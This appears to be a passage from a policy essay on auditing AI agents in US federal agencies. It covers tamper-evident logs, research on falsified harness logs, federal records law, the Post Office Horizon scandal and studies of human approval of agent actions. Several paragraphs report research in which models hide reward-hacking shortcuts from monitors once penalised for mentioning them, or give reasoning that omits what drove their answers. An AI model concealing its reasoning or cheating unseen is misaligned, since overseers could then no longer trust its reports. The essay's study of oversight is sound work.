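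So an outside party has to hold a copy of the latest hash. That one hash is enough because it depends on every entry so far. A federal agency could send its inspector general the latest hash, which is only 32 bytes, every hour. If the administrator then rewrote entry 48,213, the new chain would no longer produce the hash that the inspector general holds. Entries written since the last copy could still be changed without detection, so sending copies more often would leave fewer entries exposed.

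A hash chain is an awkward way to prove anything about a single entry. To confirm that entry 48,213 was in the log that morning, the recipient's lawyer would need the content of every entry between it and the inspector general's hash, most of it about other people's benefits.

A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, remains. With four entries:

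```
a = H(m1)   b = H(m2)   c = H(m3)   d = H(m4)
ab = H(a || b)          cd = H(c || d)
root = H(ab || cd)
```

To prove that m3 is in the log, the agency gives the lawyer m3 and two hashes, d and ab. The lawyer computes c from m3, then cd from c and d, then the root from ab and cd, and compares it with the root that the inspector general holds. This is called an inclusion proof. The lawyer can check it without seeing the other three entries.

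Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below it, so a proof for one entry in a log of n entries needs about log2 n hashes. A log of four entries needs two hashes per proof, and a log of a million needs 20, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a log of this kind for agents on personal computers and measured proofs of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, at 10,000 entries.

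If A signs the approval with a PIV card, the log can also prove that A's key was used to approve the batch. According to Surapani and colleagues, proving that the person understood and intended the specific effect is a separate, open problem that more cryptography can't solve.

### A flight recorder and its price

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined these techniques in a working prototype. It intercepts each tool call and writes the eight-part record in a strict format, so that the same event always produces the same bytes. It adds the record to a hash chain. After every 100 events it builds a Merkle tree over the batch and combines the tree's root M_t with the previous batch's result:

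R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1))

The recorder then publishes R_t on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. The agency keeps the events themselves, encrypted if it wishes, and can release the keys to three events without revealing the other 97.

To test the recorder, the three researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed those at the last entry because no later entry held a hash that would reveal the change. Adding the Merkle trees exposed all of them. An operator could also keep two versions of the log and show each to a different audience. Both versions would pass every internal check, so the published roots were needed to detect this fraud.

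The full system took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes of storage per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. About one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because it closed a batch. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost a projected $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. The workloads were mostly synthetic, but included 38 events from real coding agents.

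A federal agency can't really use cost as a reason not to keep these records. ATARC estimated that 1,000 agents would generate 7.4 million authentication events a day. If each event produced one entry, the recorder would need about 43 minutes of computing time for each day's entries, mostly to close batches, along with 3.8 gigabytes of storage and $170 in blockchain fees.

The agency probably does not need to spend the $170 on the public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and recommend the blockchain for disputes between parties who never agreed on a neutral record keeper. A federal agency has an inspector general who can hold its hashes. The blockchain might be more useful in a dispute with a state government over whose agent supplied the wrong wages.

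### Actions that never reach the log

Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal. Their recorder protects only the events it receives, so if an agent bypasses the recorder, its action leaves no record there. Chains and sequence numbers help a little, since removing an entry leaves a gap, but they can't reveal an action that was never recorded.

The software that writes agent logs can be unreliable, and a hash chain may not reveal it. In most agent products, the log comes from the harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a hash chain to the log of one harness, a coding tool called aider, and then made aider falsify the log. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

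Besides this sabotage, the researchers found gaps in the logs that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls and prompts the model to send only one, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs with an unmodified copy, 19 of 28 logs lacked material for this or a similar reason, yet each incomplete log read as an orderly account of the task.

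Reading a log carefully is an unreliable way to tell whether it has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs and asked people and AI models to judge whether each log was genuine. Panels of three people identified 37 per cent of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the genuine ones. The best model identified 49 per cent of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the genuine ones. The researchers had screened out clumsy alterations, so these rates apply to fairly careful ones.

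Zhao gives a short proof that no test that reads only the agent's own log can establish that every action had approval. Applied to the benefits agent, the proof compares two versions of one morning. In the first, the agent suspends 400 payments, all with approval. In the second, it also suspends a 401st without approval and writes no entry for it. The log is identical in both versions, including its hashes, so the test must give the same result for both, even though every suspension had approval only in the first.

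The remedy is a second record that the agent's software doesn't write. The benefits agency already has one in the payment system, which must register every suspension to carry it out. If the agent's log shows 400 suspensions and the payment system shows 401, the log is missing at least one. An auditor should also check for entries in the agent's log that have no counterpart in the payment system, because they may be invented.

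Dai and colleagues built a general version, a ledger outside the harness that records the harness's traffic with the model and the processes the harness starts. In a test whose rules they fixed in advance, they compared the ledger with the harness's own log and detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 genuine logs. The tasks were coding jobs of at most seven minutes, and longer government workflows may be messier. They also audited 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

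The approval, too, needs a record from a system other than the agent. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which a user clicks "confirm" in an agent's chat window and the agent emails a document to a press address. The agent's log records the click, but company policy requires a permission from the authorisation server, and that server's complete log contains none. The company's claim that a person approves every external email is therefore false, despite the recorded click. In the benefits case, a record of A's approval is much better evidence if it comes from the agency's login server than if it comes from wage-agent-07.

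A single exception refutes such a claim, but supporting it takes a complete independent record. Often nobody can tell whether the claim is true. If the login server lost its log for that hour during a storage migration, someone may have given the approval even though no record of it remains. Zhao would report the loss as a record-keeping failure and leave open whether anyone gave the approval.

### Correct records of wrong facts

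Even if both records were complete and agreed, entry 48,213 would still contain the wrong wage. The payment system would correctly show that the agent suspended payment 217, and the outside ledger would correctly show that the agent read $2,310 in the wage file. But that figure was already wrong when the agent read it, and the hash chain preserved it unchanged.

Zhang accepts the same limit in *Right to History*. An agent runs each command outside the recorder and then reports the result to it. The recorder checks the report's format but not whether the result is real. Its log can therefore help in a dispute by proving which agent made which claim and when, but it can't prove that the claim is true.

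Dai and colleagues tried a harder version of the problem. They placed a small program between a coding test and the harness. It changed failing results into passing ones before the model or the log received them, so the record of the model's traffic was false too. The exit code that the operating system keeps when a program ends still revealed the failure in all 11 runs where there was one to hide. The general remedy is to check against a source that doesn't share the error. For wages, that might be the recipient's pay slip, which a caseworker could ask for before the payment stops.

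The file's hash does help afterwards, because an investigator can use it to confirm that an archived wage file is the exact version the agent used, and then compare that file with the employer's correction. But the agency must still have the file, which depends on its retention duties. The system in *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the chain still verifies. This is a sensible way to protect privacy, but a log can then pass its integrity check after most of the evidence has been erased.

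### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The entry also includes the model's stated reason, that wages of $2,310 exceed the limit. The model produced that sentence the way it produces all its text, by predicting what should come next. Many current models also write out their reasoning at length before they answer. An audit trail could include all of this reasoning, and NIST asked the public how agents might record their intent. But text that reads like an explanation may leave out what determined the answer. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" when it reflects the real causes of the answer.

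*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions, first plain and then with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Both models are old now, and the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. Explanations that left out the hint also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not a reliable sign of candour for an investigator.

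Training can make the problem worse by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning might have concluded that the model had improved. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same effect in experiments at OpenAI. A model penalised for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks learned to hide the intention and went on cheating.

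An agency could create the same incentive with good intentions, for example by retraining the benefits agent whenever its stated reason refers to something it shouldn't consider, such as a recipient's neighbourhood. The agent might then stop considering neighbourhoods, or it might only stop mentioning them, and the log would look better in both cases.

Written reasoning still has some value as evidence. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that models have much more trouble hiding what they are doing when a task is too hard to complete without writing out the steps. This is somewhat reassuring for audits of agents that plan long cyber operations, but less relevant to the benefits agent, which can compare $2,310 with $1,950 without writing out any steps.

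Bindschaedler and colleagues left the model's reasoning out of their recorder. They argue that reasoning varies between models and versions and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that the model's supplier may forbid customers to log it. I would still record it in a benefits agency, because a stated reason gives the recipient something specific to dispute. But an investigator should treat that reason as a hypothesis about why the agent acted.

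If the agency has kept the model version, the instructions and the input files, an investigator can test the hypothesis by running the comparison again with the wage changed to $1,900. If the agent no longer suspends the payment, the wage mattered; if it still does, the stated reason was at best incomplete. The investigator would have to run each version several times, because a model's output can vary between runs, and the test may be impossible if the supplier has retired the model. The entry's lines for software and data make this test possible, so they may explain more about the decision than the line that gives the reason.

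### The Post Office Horizon case

The best-known case of people punished on the strength of computer records involved Horizon, an ordinary accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the state-owned British Post Office. The Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of them. Staff logged in under their own user names, and Horizon recorded each sale and cash delivery and calculated how much money the branch should have. When the till held less, the record showed a shortfall, and the sub-postmaster was the obvious person to blame.

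Over the next 16 years, British courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. From 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence.

In 2019, the High Court ruled on a claim by 555 sub-postmasters in *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 6: Horizon Issues)*. Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs could make Horizon show shortfalls that didn't exist and that the original version was "not remotely robust". One bug is named after Dalmellington in Scotland, where a screen failed to close properly in 2015 after a delivery of £8,000 in cash. Each time the user pressed the key again, Horizon recorded the same delivery again. It recorded the delivery four times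 in all, so the branch seemed to be missing £24,000.

The judge also found that Fujitsu's engineers could insert, change and delete branch data remotely, without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had long denied this. In the older version, some insertions could look as if the sub-postmaster had made them.

Fujitsu archived Horizon's branch transactions with sequence numbers and checksums, a simpler form of the tamper protection that hashes give a modern log. These could help show that nobody had altered the archive, but three of the four Dalmellington delivery records were already false when the software wrote them. A hash chain with an outside copy would have been better at detecting engineers' later edits and deletions. It would not have exposed an engineer who added a transaction under a sub-postmaster's name, because a new entry extends the chain correctly even if it has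 the wrong name on it.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024. A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published its first volume in July 2025. Williams concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original system could make errors, and that the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". At least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

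Records also helped clear the sub-postmasters. In the 2019 case, expert witnesses used the Known Error Log and the large archive of support tickets kept by Fujitsu's engineers to identify the bugs and trace their effects on branch accounts. After the Dalmellington incident, Fujitsu searched its data and found 112 similar cases over five years. Without such records, the sub-postmasters would have had little evidence beyond their own testimony.

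For years, Fujitsu's log of privileged access recorded when engineers logged on and off but not what they did in between. Recording their actions would have made remote changes much easier to find and might well have ended the prosecutions sooner.

But for most of that time the sub-postmasters couldn't get the records that would have helped them. The Post Office resisted handing over the Known Error Log even during the litigation. The transaction data used to convict had user names on it, while the error log and the tickets described faults in the system. In the benefits case, the equivalent would be the agency's own reports of late wage files and earlier mistakes by wage-agent-07. Official A and the 30 recipients would need to see those reports before anyone decided who was at fault.

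## Which agent records federal law requires agencies to keep

Suppose one of the 30 people whose payments stopped on 5 December 2026 appeals in August 2027. The appeal would test the argument's third premise, that the agency keeps the log and the right people can read it. Whether the agency still has the log depends on two sets of federal rules, one for records and one for cybersecurity logs, which have different purposes and retention periods.

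### The Federal Records Act

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to create and keep records that adequately document their decisions, procedures and essential transactions, among other things. Because the duty includes creating records, an agency could in principle breach it by running an AI agent that leaves no adequate account of its decisions.

Recorded information in any format is a federal record if it meets two conditions. An agency must have made or received it under federal law or in the course of public business. It must also be something the agency has preserved, or should preserve, as evidence of what the government did or for the information in it. A line in an agent's log can therefore be a federal record, as a signed letter can.

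An agency may destroy a record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. A schedule lists types of record and how long to keep each. The General Records Schedules cover types that most agencies have, and each agency writes its own schedules for records specific to its work, such as benefit case files. Material that isn't a record needs no schedule, so the Act doesn't stop an agency from deleting it at any time.

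Outsiders can do little to enforce these requirements. In *Armstrong v. Bush* (1991), the federal appeals court in Washington held that private parties cannot sue directly to stop officials from destroying records in breach of their agency's guidelines. How an agency first classifies its material therefore matters a lot.

### How the National Archives applies the Act to AI

The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memo to all agencies dated 21 August 2026, states that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. A prompt, answer or log may be a record, depending on factors that include whether the agency used it in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, built it into its systems, controlled it, or has a business or legal reason to keep it.

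An employee who asks a chatbot background questions for a white paper but never uses or shares the answers has probably not created a record, even if the search history survives. If the employee pastes an answer into a decision memo, that answer is probably a record. Will (2026) reports in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that each agency is mainly responsible for drawing this line. AI had over 3.4 million users across government in May, so in practice employees with no training in records law make many of these decisions.

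The guidance applies the same reasoning to audit trails. If an employee switches on an AI product's query history only as a memory aid, and neither circulates the history nor uses it to make decisions, it is likely a personal file. An agency may also keep an audit trail of everything staff do on their work devices. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) quotes the memo's position that "mere retention" of such a trail does not establish that it is a record. The trail would become one if, for example, the agency captured it and used it in an investigation.

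The National Archives lists five common uses of AI: answering research questions, summarising documents, drafting, transcribing or summarising meetings, and revising text. In all five, a person gives an instruction and gets text back. The list does not include using an agent to prepare and carry out 400 suspensions, though the National Archives says it may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

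The general test still applies to such an agent. The log is probably a record from the moment the software writes it, because the benefits agency relies on wage-agent-07's comparison to make decisions, the agent is part of the agency's systems, and the log documents 400 transactions. The agency could argue that the log is just an audit trail it happens to retain, since the payment system and the case files already document the suspensions. That argument is weak if the log is the only evidence of what Official A saw on the screen or which wage file the agent read.

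But the agency whose conduct is in question decides whether the log is a record. If it treats the log as a record only once it opens an investigation, it can avoid having a record by not investigating. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue more generally that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively shield their decisions from oversight. The U.S. Army (2025) had already warned that people could use AI to get around records and disclosure rules on a large scale.

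The National Archives' approach is reasonable for chatbots, because few people would benefit from agencies keeping every abandoned query. The objection is much stronger for agents, since a single tool call can stop somebody's income. An audit trail's status can also depend on a decision made after the software writes it, as *NARA's AI Records Guidance (AC 11.2026)*, a blog post from the records software vendor Qflow, points out. An agency that deletes its agent logs quickly may therefore find out too late that it needed them.

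### Records that an agency may destroy early

Agencies can discard some records after a short time. Transitory records are routine ones that an agency needs only briefly, generally for less than 180 days. Intermediary records exist only to help create a later record. Neither kind documents significant decisions or actions, according to the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023).

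The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) gives examples that look a lot like an agent's by-products, including database queries used to create a report, routine calculations, and copies of files that a state government sends for input into a federal system. If a system only combines data from other systems and passes the result on, all of its content can be intermediary. A hurried records officer might well put the benefits agent in that category, since it takes in wage and payment data, compares them and sends a list to the payment system.

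The wage file does not qualify as an intermediary record, because such a record must not be needed as evidence of decision-making and the wage file is the main evidence for 400 decisions. The National Archives also excludes from this category early versions of records with comments that show decision-making and are missing from the final record. By the same reasoning, the agency should keep the agent's stated reason unless the case file already contains it.

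The general schedule lets an agency keep intermediary records for as long as it has a business use for them. But the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023), which the department updated in August 2026, replaced that flexibility with a fixed limit of 180 days because the department wants a clear, uniform cutoff. If the benefits agency had the same rule and misclassified the wage file as an intermediary record, it would delete the file in early June 2027, two months before the appeal, and only the file's hash would remain in the log.

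### Why security logs are not enough

OMB set detailed logging rules in 2021, after the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers got into federal networks through a software update. Under memorandum M-21-31, agencies had to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cold storage. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that 20 of 23 agencies missed the August 2023 deadline for reaching the required logging level.

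*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) rescinded that memorandum on 22 May 2026, on the grounds that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The replacement, M-26-14, requires agencies to keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Like OMB's identity memorandum, M-19-17, it excludes national security systems. It also excludes some other defence and intelligence systems.

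An agency that deleted its cybersecurity event logs after 12 months would satisfy OMB but could still breach the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 3.2* (2023), which sets a retention period of 30 months. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 3.2, Information Systems Security Records* (2024) explains that an OMB memorandum can require agencies to keep logs, but only an approved schedule can authorise their destruction. It is uncertain whether the 30-month period still applies, because the schedule defines these logs as the ones M-21-31 required, and M-21-31 is no longer in force. Unless the National Archives revises that entry, keeping the logs for 30 months is the safe choice.

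M-26-14 requires logs that help investigators determine which identity performed an operation and which data it accessed, changed or destroyed. Those logs would show that wage-agent-07 suspended payment 217. The minimum list doesn't include the wage figure, the stated reason or what A saw.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued more detailed guidance on 20 August 2026. Its Logging Reference Architecture advises agencies to log users' prompts, system prompts, model outputs, and agents' decisions and actions, according to *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026), a post by a firm that sells logging services to agencies. One day later, the National Archives issued guidance built around chat rather than agents that act.

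The publication also triggered OMB's deadlines. By 18 December 2026, agencies must reach the first level of M-26-14's scale. For a given system, that means an inventory covering at least 70 per cent of its hardware and software, and usable logs from at least half of what is in the inventory. An agency could therefore pass with usable logs from 35 per cent of the system's hardware and software. Regular hashing of logs isn't required until the third level, due in July 2027.

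Even a complete security log has a different purpose from a decision record. A security analyst wants to know whether an intruder used the agent's account, and usually needs the answer soon. In the log for payment 217, the analyst would see the right agent using a valid token to take a permitted action, and would look no further. An appeals officer needs to know whether the $2,310 was correct, perhaps years later. The security schedule expressly does not apply to "system data or content", so the agency can't use the 30-month rule to justify destroying the evidence behind a benefits decision.

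### Logs that a vendor holds

The fullest log is often on the vendor's servers. Under the August guidance, an agency has not necessarily "received" information that a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively retains, unless someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system for official use. But the definition of "made" includes what contractors create on an agency's behalf. If a contractor runs the benefits agent for the agency, the case for treating its log as a federal record is much stronger than it is for an employee's chat history. M-26-14 also covers systems that third parties operate for an agency.

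A legal duty to keep a log is not much use if the agency can't get the log. *Ephemerality and Managing Records in the Age of AI* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) warns that much of the information AI tools create disappears by design or survives somewhere the organisation did not expect. Agencies therefore depend on their contracts for access to logs.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many government-wide contracts, issued a standard AI clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause protects "government usage context". This is information that exists because the government used AI and that either reveals how the government works or supports a material inference about its non-public activities. An agent's prompts and tool calls would often fit that description. Cloud hosts and support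 firms may access government data only as the contract work requires, and the clause's obligations also apply to subcontractors that handle the data.

These terms mainly restrict who can see and use the data. Will does not mention a minimum period for which a vendor must keep an agent's logs. The March draft would have given the government ownership of inputs and outputs and required contractors to report incidents within 72 hours, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Will's account of the October version does not cover incident reporting, but it describes a seven-day deadline for telling the government about material changes that increase bias, weaken safeguards or degrade performance. A vendor might not have to report an ordinary model update under that provision, even though an investigator would need the old version to rerun the wage comparison. The benefits agency should write its own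 terms on log retention, export and model versions into the contract.

### What the benefits agency has to keep

How long the agency keeps something depends mainly on what it is, and not on whether AI produced it. On the most natural reading of the rules, the agency's duties would be:

| Material | Probable status | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Each suspension, with its reason and A's approval | Decision record | The period in the agency's own schedule for benefit cases |
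| Wage file the agent read | Evidence for the decisions | As long as the case files |
| Agent's proposed list and stated reasons | Evidence for the decisions, unless the case files already contain them | As long as the case files |
| A's PIV card signature, if A signed | Digital signature record | 7.5 to 20.5 years, and until after the agency destroys the approval itself |
| Log of the agent's actions, as a security record | Cybersecurity event log | 30 months, to June 2029; OMB's minimum ends in December 2027 |
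| Log-in and access files for the agent's account | System access record | If the system is highly sensitive, six years after the password changes or the account closes; otherwise until business use ends |
| Instructions and code written by or for the agency | Federal record | The period in the schedule that applies to them |
| Unmodified commercial model | Not a record | No duty under the Act |

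Entry 48,213 belongs in more than one row because it is both a security log and evidence for a decision. The agency should copy it into the recipient's case file, because security staff may lawfully delete their copy in 2029 without knowing that anyone else needs it.

Qflow reports that no general schedule authorises agencies to dispose of data they manage separately just to train AI. If the benefits agency built a training set from the 30 mistakes, it would have to keep that set until it had its own approved schedule. This would apply even if a records officer had misread the rules and already deleted the wage file that caused the mistakes.

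### Who can read the records

The agency's inspector general has the easiest access to its records. The Inspector General Act gives inspectors general a right to nearly all of their agency's records, and they can subpoena documents from a vendor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, also has a legal right to agency records and can sue if an agency refuses, although the White House can block such a suit for some deliberative and law enforcement records. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but disputes over executive privilege can last longer than the agency has to keep a log.

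CISA and the FBI can request logs under M-26-14 after a known or suspected compromise. An agent that follows its instructions and reads an outdated wage file hasn't been compromised, so this provision wouldn't let them request the logs for the 30 suspensions.

Courts can order parties to hand over relevant material even if it is not a federal record, and an agency that reasonably expects a lawsuit must stop deleting potential evidence. Discovery is narrower in a suit that challenges the suspension itself, because the court normally reviews the administrative record the agency compiles.

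Anyone can request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) without giving a reason. Agencies may withhold classified information, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, internal deliberations and legal advice, material whose release would unjustifiably invade someone's privacy, and certain law enforcement records. A journalist who asked for the log of all 400 suspensions could expect the agency to remove names and wages. The vendor might object to releasing the agent's instructions as confidential, and the agency might argue that the proposed list was part of its deliberations. FOIA does not require an agency to recreate a log it has destroyed.

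The recipient can use FOIA too, and the agency can't use the privacy exemption to withhold the recipient's own wage information. The Privacy Act of 1974 also gives citizens and permanent residents a right to see records about themselves, with exceptions for some investigations and for material prepared for litigation. But that right covers only records in a system from which the agency retrieves information by a person's name or other personal identifier. The case file would normally qualify, but the agent's log might not if staff look up its entries only by batch and time.

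A recipient who asks for "my file" could therefore get a case note showing the $2,310 and never learn that the agent's log exists. The agency could largely prevent this by printing the log entry's number and the wage file's date on the suspension notice.

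## What a human approval shows

The agency may have kept every record it should by the appeal in August 2027. Those records show that Official A opened a batch of 400 suspensions, saw only totals and approved the batch 40 seconds later. The argument's fourth premise is that this approval reflected a judgement about the action. The premise would hold even if A had studied payment 217 and wrongly concluded that it should be stopped. It fails if A's approval depended little on the payments in the batch.

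### What the official approves

Officials use "human in the loop" for several arrangements, and an approval means something different in each.

The agent might stop before every suspension and show A one recipient's case. The log would then contain 400 approvals, each tied to a payment.

A might instead approve a plan before the agent starts, such as "compare the wage file with the income limit and suspend every payment above it". A could object to the method, for instance because it doesn't allow for late corrections from employers, but nobody would yet know whom the plan would affect. Surapani and colleagues argue that consent at the start is not enough oversight, because a person must also be able to stop the agent midway.

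In the benefits case, A approves a finished batch. If 7.5 per cent of the agent's suspensions are wrong (30 in 400), a batch of 400 will almost certainly contain at least one error. A conscientious official who could only accept or reject whole batches would have to reject every one. A's approval of the batch therefore provides almost no information about payment 217.

Finally, the agent might act without waiting for A's approval, while A monitors it and can stop it. The log may then contain no entry by A. The only sign of A's judgement would be that A didn't intervene, and the log would look the same if A hadn't been monitoring the agent.

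In practice people mix these arrangements. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that they set limits in advance, watch the agent work and check the result afterwards, and that how much they check varies with risk, trust and time pressure.

### Approval as evidence

An approval is evidence that a suspension is sound only if the official would have been less likely to approve an unsound one. The likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is:

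LR = P(approve | sound) / P(approve | unsound)

The numerator is the probability that the official approves a sound case, and the denominator is the probability that the same official approves an unsound one. The odds that a case is sound after approval equal the odds before review multiplied by this ratio.

Of A's 400 cases, 370 are sound and 30 are not, so the odds that a case is sound are about 12.3 to 1 before review. If a reviewer approves 99 per cent of sound cases and 95 per cent of unsound ones, the ratio of those rates is 1.04, and approval raises the odds only to about 12.8 to 1. Of the cases this reviewer approves, 7.2 per cent are unsound, compared with 7.5 per cent of all cases.

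A second reviewer also approves 99 per cent of sound cases but only 20 per cent of unsound ones. The ratio of the two approval rates is 4.95, and the error share falls to 1.6 per cent. About six of the 30 wrong suspensions would go ahead, instead of 28 or 29.

The two reviewers would look fairly similar in an audit trail, because the first approves about 99 per cent of all cases and the second about 93 per cent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless, since most cases may deserve approval. To calculate the ratio, the agency has to independently determine which cases were unsound and then check what the reviewer did with them. Few audit trails include that information.

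If a caseworker needs three minutes to open a file, check the wages and look for a correction, a careful review of 400 cases takes 20 hours, but A spent 40 seconds. An agency that received a batch of that size every working day would need two and a half full-time reviewers, not counting leave and meetings.

### Officials who receive algorithmic advice

The usual explanation for a hasty approval is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes failing to act because the software gave no warning from acting on its wrong advice. A's approval of the 30 wrong suspensions would be an example of the latter.

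Experiments on public-sector decisions offer limited support for this explanation. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, each with between 605 and 1,345 participants. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence and came from either an algorithm or a human expert. None of the experiments found automation bias.

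In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found a different problem, which they call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. This did not appear in the third experiment, whose 1,345 participants were civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm. The researchers suspect the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

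If selective adherence occurred in a benefits agency, a reviewer might catch an error in one recipient's case but let the same error through in another's. The likelihood ratio would then differ between groups of recipients, and an average over all cases would hide the difference.

Interviews also suggest that frontline officials don't simply obey software. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow found that officials most often combined an algorithm's output with their own judgement. Some ignored the algorithm, and few deferred to it. Interviews are weaker evidence than experiments here, because people may not notice their deference or may not want to admit it.

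Training might help. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a task in which they had seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After each answer, an AI system or a human analyst usually offered advice, and the cadets could change their answer. The cadets did so about half as often as a comparison group of 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested. This difference in testing had practically no effect on the public sample.

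The researchers conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education may be why. But the cadets also got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, so they may have changed fewer answers because they were better at the task. The public survey was also done three years earlier. The results are still encouraging where reviewers know the subject well enough to reach their own answer.

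Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Months of good batches from wage-agent-07 may therefore make A less likely to catch a bad one.

### People who approve an agent's actions

The Dutch participants had contrary evidence in front of them. People who supervise agents often get many short requests, with little information and other work waiting. Data from 2026 suggest that they review much less carefully.

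Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of 34 approved or denied each action individually. They approved 94.1 per cent of the necessary actions and 40.3 per cent of the others.

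Some of those approvals are easy to defend. In this group, 88 per cent let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, and only 21 per cent let it post publicly that the user was away. Participants spent about eight seconds on each action and reviewed only 18, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond after reviewing hundreds of actions.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early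 in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment, where none of their own files were at risk. They might have been more careful with their own files, but probably not enough to make the 13.6 per cent figure reassuring.

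The table applies these results to the benefits example, in which 7.5 per cent of cases are unsound before review. Anthropic doesn't report how often its testers approved safe commands, so the last two rows assume the 97 per cent approval rate of ordinary users.

| Reviewer | Approves sound cases | Approves unsound cases | Likelihood ratio | Errors among approved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, careless | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 7.2% |
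| Hypothetical, careful | 99% | 20% | 4.95 | 1.6% |
| Yan's participants, each action | 94.1% | 40.3% | 2.3 | 3.4% |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 97% | 86.4% | 1.12 | 6.7% |
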